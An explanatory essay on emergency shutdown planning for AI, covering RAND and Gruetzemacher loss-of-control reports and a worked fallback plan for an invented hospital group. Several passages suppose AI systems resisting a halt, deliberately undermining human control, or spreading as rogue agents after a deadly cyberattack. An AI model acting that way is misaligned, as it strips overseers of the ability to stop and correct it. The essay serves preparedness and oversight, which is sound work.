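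When the fallback for an AI system is people, their skills may fade. Hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment as they adopt AI, according to Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. A hospital that is only now adopting a model still has staff who can do the work without it. It can test how well they do that work now, and repeat the test every year to see whether they are getting worse.

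### Switching a misbehaving model back on

The case for separate restart rules is the strongest of the four. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of its July restart, and Ireland's health service had to write its restart rules during the crisis. An AI shutdown plan can specify in advance who approves a restart and what evidence they need.

However, a misbehaving model can't be repaired in the same way as a hacked computer. After a ransomware attack, staff can wipe the machine and restore a copy from before the intruders arrived. Restoring the same model would bring back the problem, so the developer has to retrain it, restrict it or go back to an earlier version, and customers then have to test the result. An AI system might also resist being halted, so a plan should not depend on its cooperation.

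### Emergency proposals from RAND and Gruetzemacher

Researchers have proposed plans for a much larger emergency, usually called loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively restrain an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures.

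That covers authority and rehearsal but does little about dependence. Somani and colleagues begin by noting that AI is becoming embedded in essential services, but they don't recommend in their official summary that those services prepare to run without it.

Dependence came up more directly when RAND had people role-play a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former government officials. Participants played the US president's national security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

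Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down selected systems but thought the government had little ability to do so. They asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care, and were unsure what side effects their emergency measures would have. In one exercise, they pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet services needed to coordinate a response. Reactions to an invented crisis don't show that a targeted shutdown would work, but they do suggest that a government without a plan would spend much of the emergency trying to find out who depends on what.

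*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives more detail on how to stop a system. Its framework covers only catastrophic incidents and distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that act at a preset limit and are easy to reset, like those that pause trading on stock exchanges. If a system is deliberately undermining human control, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each needing more senior approval, and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

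| Severity class | Most severe measures |
|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating systems, up to one datacentre |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of datacentres or parts of networks |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power |

Gruetzemacher argues that the damage that triggers each class of measures should roughly equal the damage the measures would do. This resembles the earlier rule for deciding when a halt is worth the damage it would do, but it leaves out the chance that the halt will work. The trigger should also depend on the damage still to come, because officials who wait until past damage reaches the threshold could miss the best time to act.

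The framework deals with dependence mainly at the level of a whole society. Gruetzemacher wants governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that people can survive. The framework gives a single hospital or bank little help with replacing a model it uses every day.

Gruetzemacher's framework also excludes detecting and verifying an incident, although OpenAI lost most of its time on those steps. Its advice on restarting fits OpenAI's experience better. Under this advice, people remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, and systems return in a limited "safe mode" while staff check them.

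Gruetzemacher also recommends that a broken circuit breaker leave the system disconnected. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, it left the run going. Disconnection is clearly the safer default for a research run, but in a hospital it is safer only if staff can manage without the system.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on where organizations deploy AI and what they permit it to do. Tighter limits could also reduce dependence, because a model used for fewer tasks is easier to replace.

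A separate RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines drastic options governments could use against a rogue AI that had spread around the world, including a global internet shutdown. A shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and probably would not fully work, because the internet has so many alternative routes. A halt this disruptive and this unlikely to succeed would make sense only against an extreme threat.

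### A plan for an invented hospital group

A hypothetical group of four hospitals uses one company's model to schedule staff and operating theatres and to write about 2,000 summaries of patients' records a day. The records are in a separate system that keeps working if the model stops. The figures are invented.

The group writes its shutdown plan before it starts using the model. Health IT leaders say this is becoming normal practice (Bruce, 2026, *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). Any nurse in charge of a ward can stop the use of the summaries there. Each hospital's duty manager can stop the model in that hospital, and an on-call manager can stop it across the group. None of them needs permission, and each manager has a named deputy. Because the group can't stop the model for anyone else, the manager who orders a halt also phones the developer.

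Some events trigger an immediate stop, such as a warning from the developer or the model changing a patient's record, which it has no permission to do. A gradual decline in the summaries' quality is harder to notice, so a pharmacist compares 50 of them, chosen at random, with the original records each day. Normally, about 1% of summaries contain a serious error, such as a missing allergy. If the pharmacist finds three or more in a day, the group stops using the summaries.

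At the normal error rate, the check would raise a false alarm about once every 72 days. If the rate jumped to 5%, the check would have a 46% chance of catching it each day. Detection would take a little over two days on average, and by then the model would have written more than 200 summaries with serious errors.

Checking 200 summaries a day and stopping the system at seven errors would catch the same jump on the first day about 88% of the time, with fewer false alarms. But at five minutes a check, this would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day, compared with just over four for the smaller sample. The group has to decide whether faster detection and fewer false alarms justify the extra hours.

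Once somebody notices a problem, the plan allows an hour to get every ward working without the model:

| Step | Time allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reach the duty manager | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The manager rules out a false alarm or orders a stop | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| A technician cuts off the model's access | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Every ward confirms that it is using the fallback | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

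If the manager is still unsure after 15 minutes, the model stops. OpenAI gives its staff twice as long, but they may have more technical evidence to examine. The hospital's hour does not include the two days it might take to notice a rise in errors, so improving the daily checks could save far more time than shortening any step in the table.

The group does not always have to stop everything. *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency* describes a nurse manager with a laminated card beside an AI triage tablet, showing when to use the full model, a lighter version or paper, depending on the power supply. The hospital group adapts this idea:

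| Card | Record summaries | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Green | On, with daily checks | The model makes the schedule |
| Amber | Off; clinicians read the records | The model suggests changes and a manager approves them |
| Red | Off; clinicians read the records | Off; staff follow the last approved schedule |

A rise in summary errors puts the group on amber. The same model writes the summaries and does the scheduling, so a fault in one is a reason to doubt the other. If nobody finds the cause within four hours, the group moves to red. Clinicians miss the summaries immediately. Stopping the scheduling does little harm at first because staff already have the week's rota, but somebody has to write a new one by hand by the following week.

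Twice a day, each ward prints a list of its patients with their medicines, allergies and next treatments. The list comes from the record system because one based on the model's summaries could contain the same errors. For anything else, clinicians read the full record, which takes 12 minutes instead of four with a summary. At 2,000 summaries a day, that adds 267 hours of work, or about 33 eight-hour shifts. The group can't find that many extra clinicians at short notice, so the plan also specifies whose records clinicians should read first and which routine appointments to postpone.

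Every ward works one eight-hour shift a year without the model, with two extra staff for safety. Observers record how long each task takes and how many mistakes staff make. If reading a record turns out to take 15 minutes, the daily shortfall would rise from 33 shifts to 46, and the group would have to postpone more appointments than it planned. Managers also practise contacting the wards without email, including once on a weekend night.

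After a halt, the medical director and the head of IT must both approve a restart. They need a written explanation of the fault from the developer, and the model must correctly summarize the records it previously got wrong. It then summarizes 200 randomly chosen records, and passes if no more than four summaries contain serious errors. A model with the normal 1% rate of serious errors would pass about 95% of the time, while one with a 5% rate would pass less than 3% of the time. The test covers only the kinds of error the pharmacist knows to look for, so the model returns on amber at one hospital for two days before the others use it.

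### Can organizations afford to rehearse?

The obvious objection to keeping people in practice at work the AI does is cost. Organizations often buy AI to save labour, and the practice uses up some of that saving. A manager may pay for drills every year and never need the fallback, while a competitor that skips them has lower costs.

If the invented hospital group has 60 wards, the yearly drills take 960 hours of extra staff time, and checking 50 summaries a day takes about 1,500 more. Together, these precautions use about 2.5% of the roughly 97,000 hours a year that the model saves clinicians. At £40 an hour, they cost about £100,000 a year. If they would cut the cost of a week-long halt from £3 million to £1 million, they would pay for themselves with more than one such halt every 20 years. If they would save only £200,000 per halt, there would have to be a halt every two years for those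 savings alone to justify them, though the daily checks also catch errors that would otherwise reach patients.

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for countries, arguing that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive AI strategy. A hospital gets only part of the benefit of its own fallback, so regulators may have to require some drills or help pay for them.

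The objection is stronger when AI does work that people never did. A hospital that uses a model to recheck every old scan for missed tumours may never have had enough radiologists to do this by hand, and drills won't fix that shortage. The realistic fallback is a second model or a smaller service that covers the patients at highest risk. Some other tasks can wait. The hospital group can do without new schedules for a few days, so it should spend most of its rehearsal time on reading patients' records, which clinicians would have to do within the first hour.
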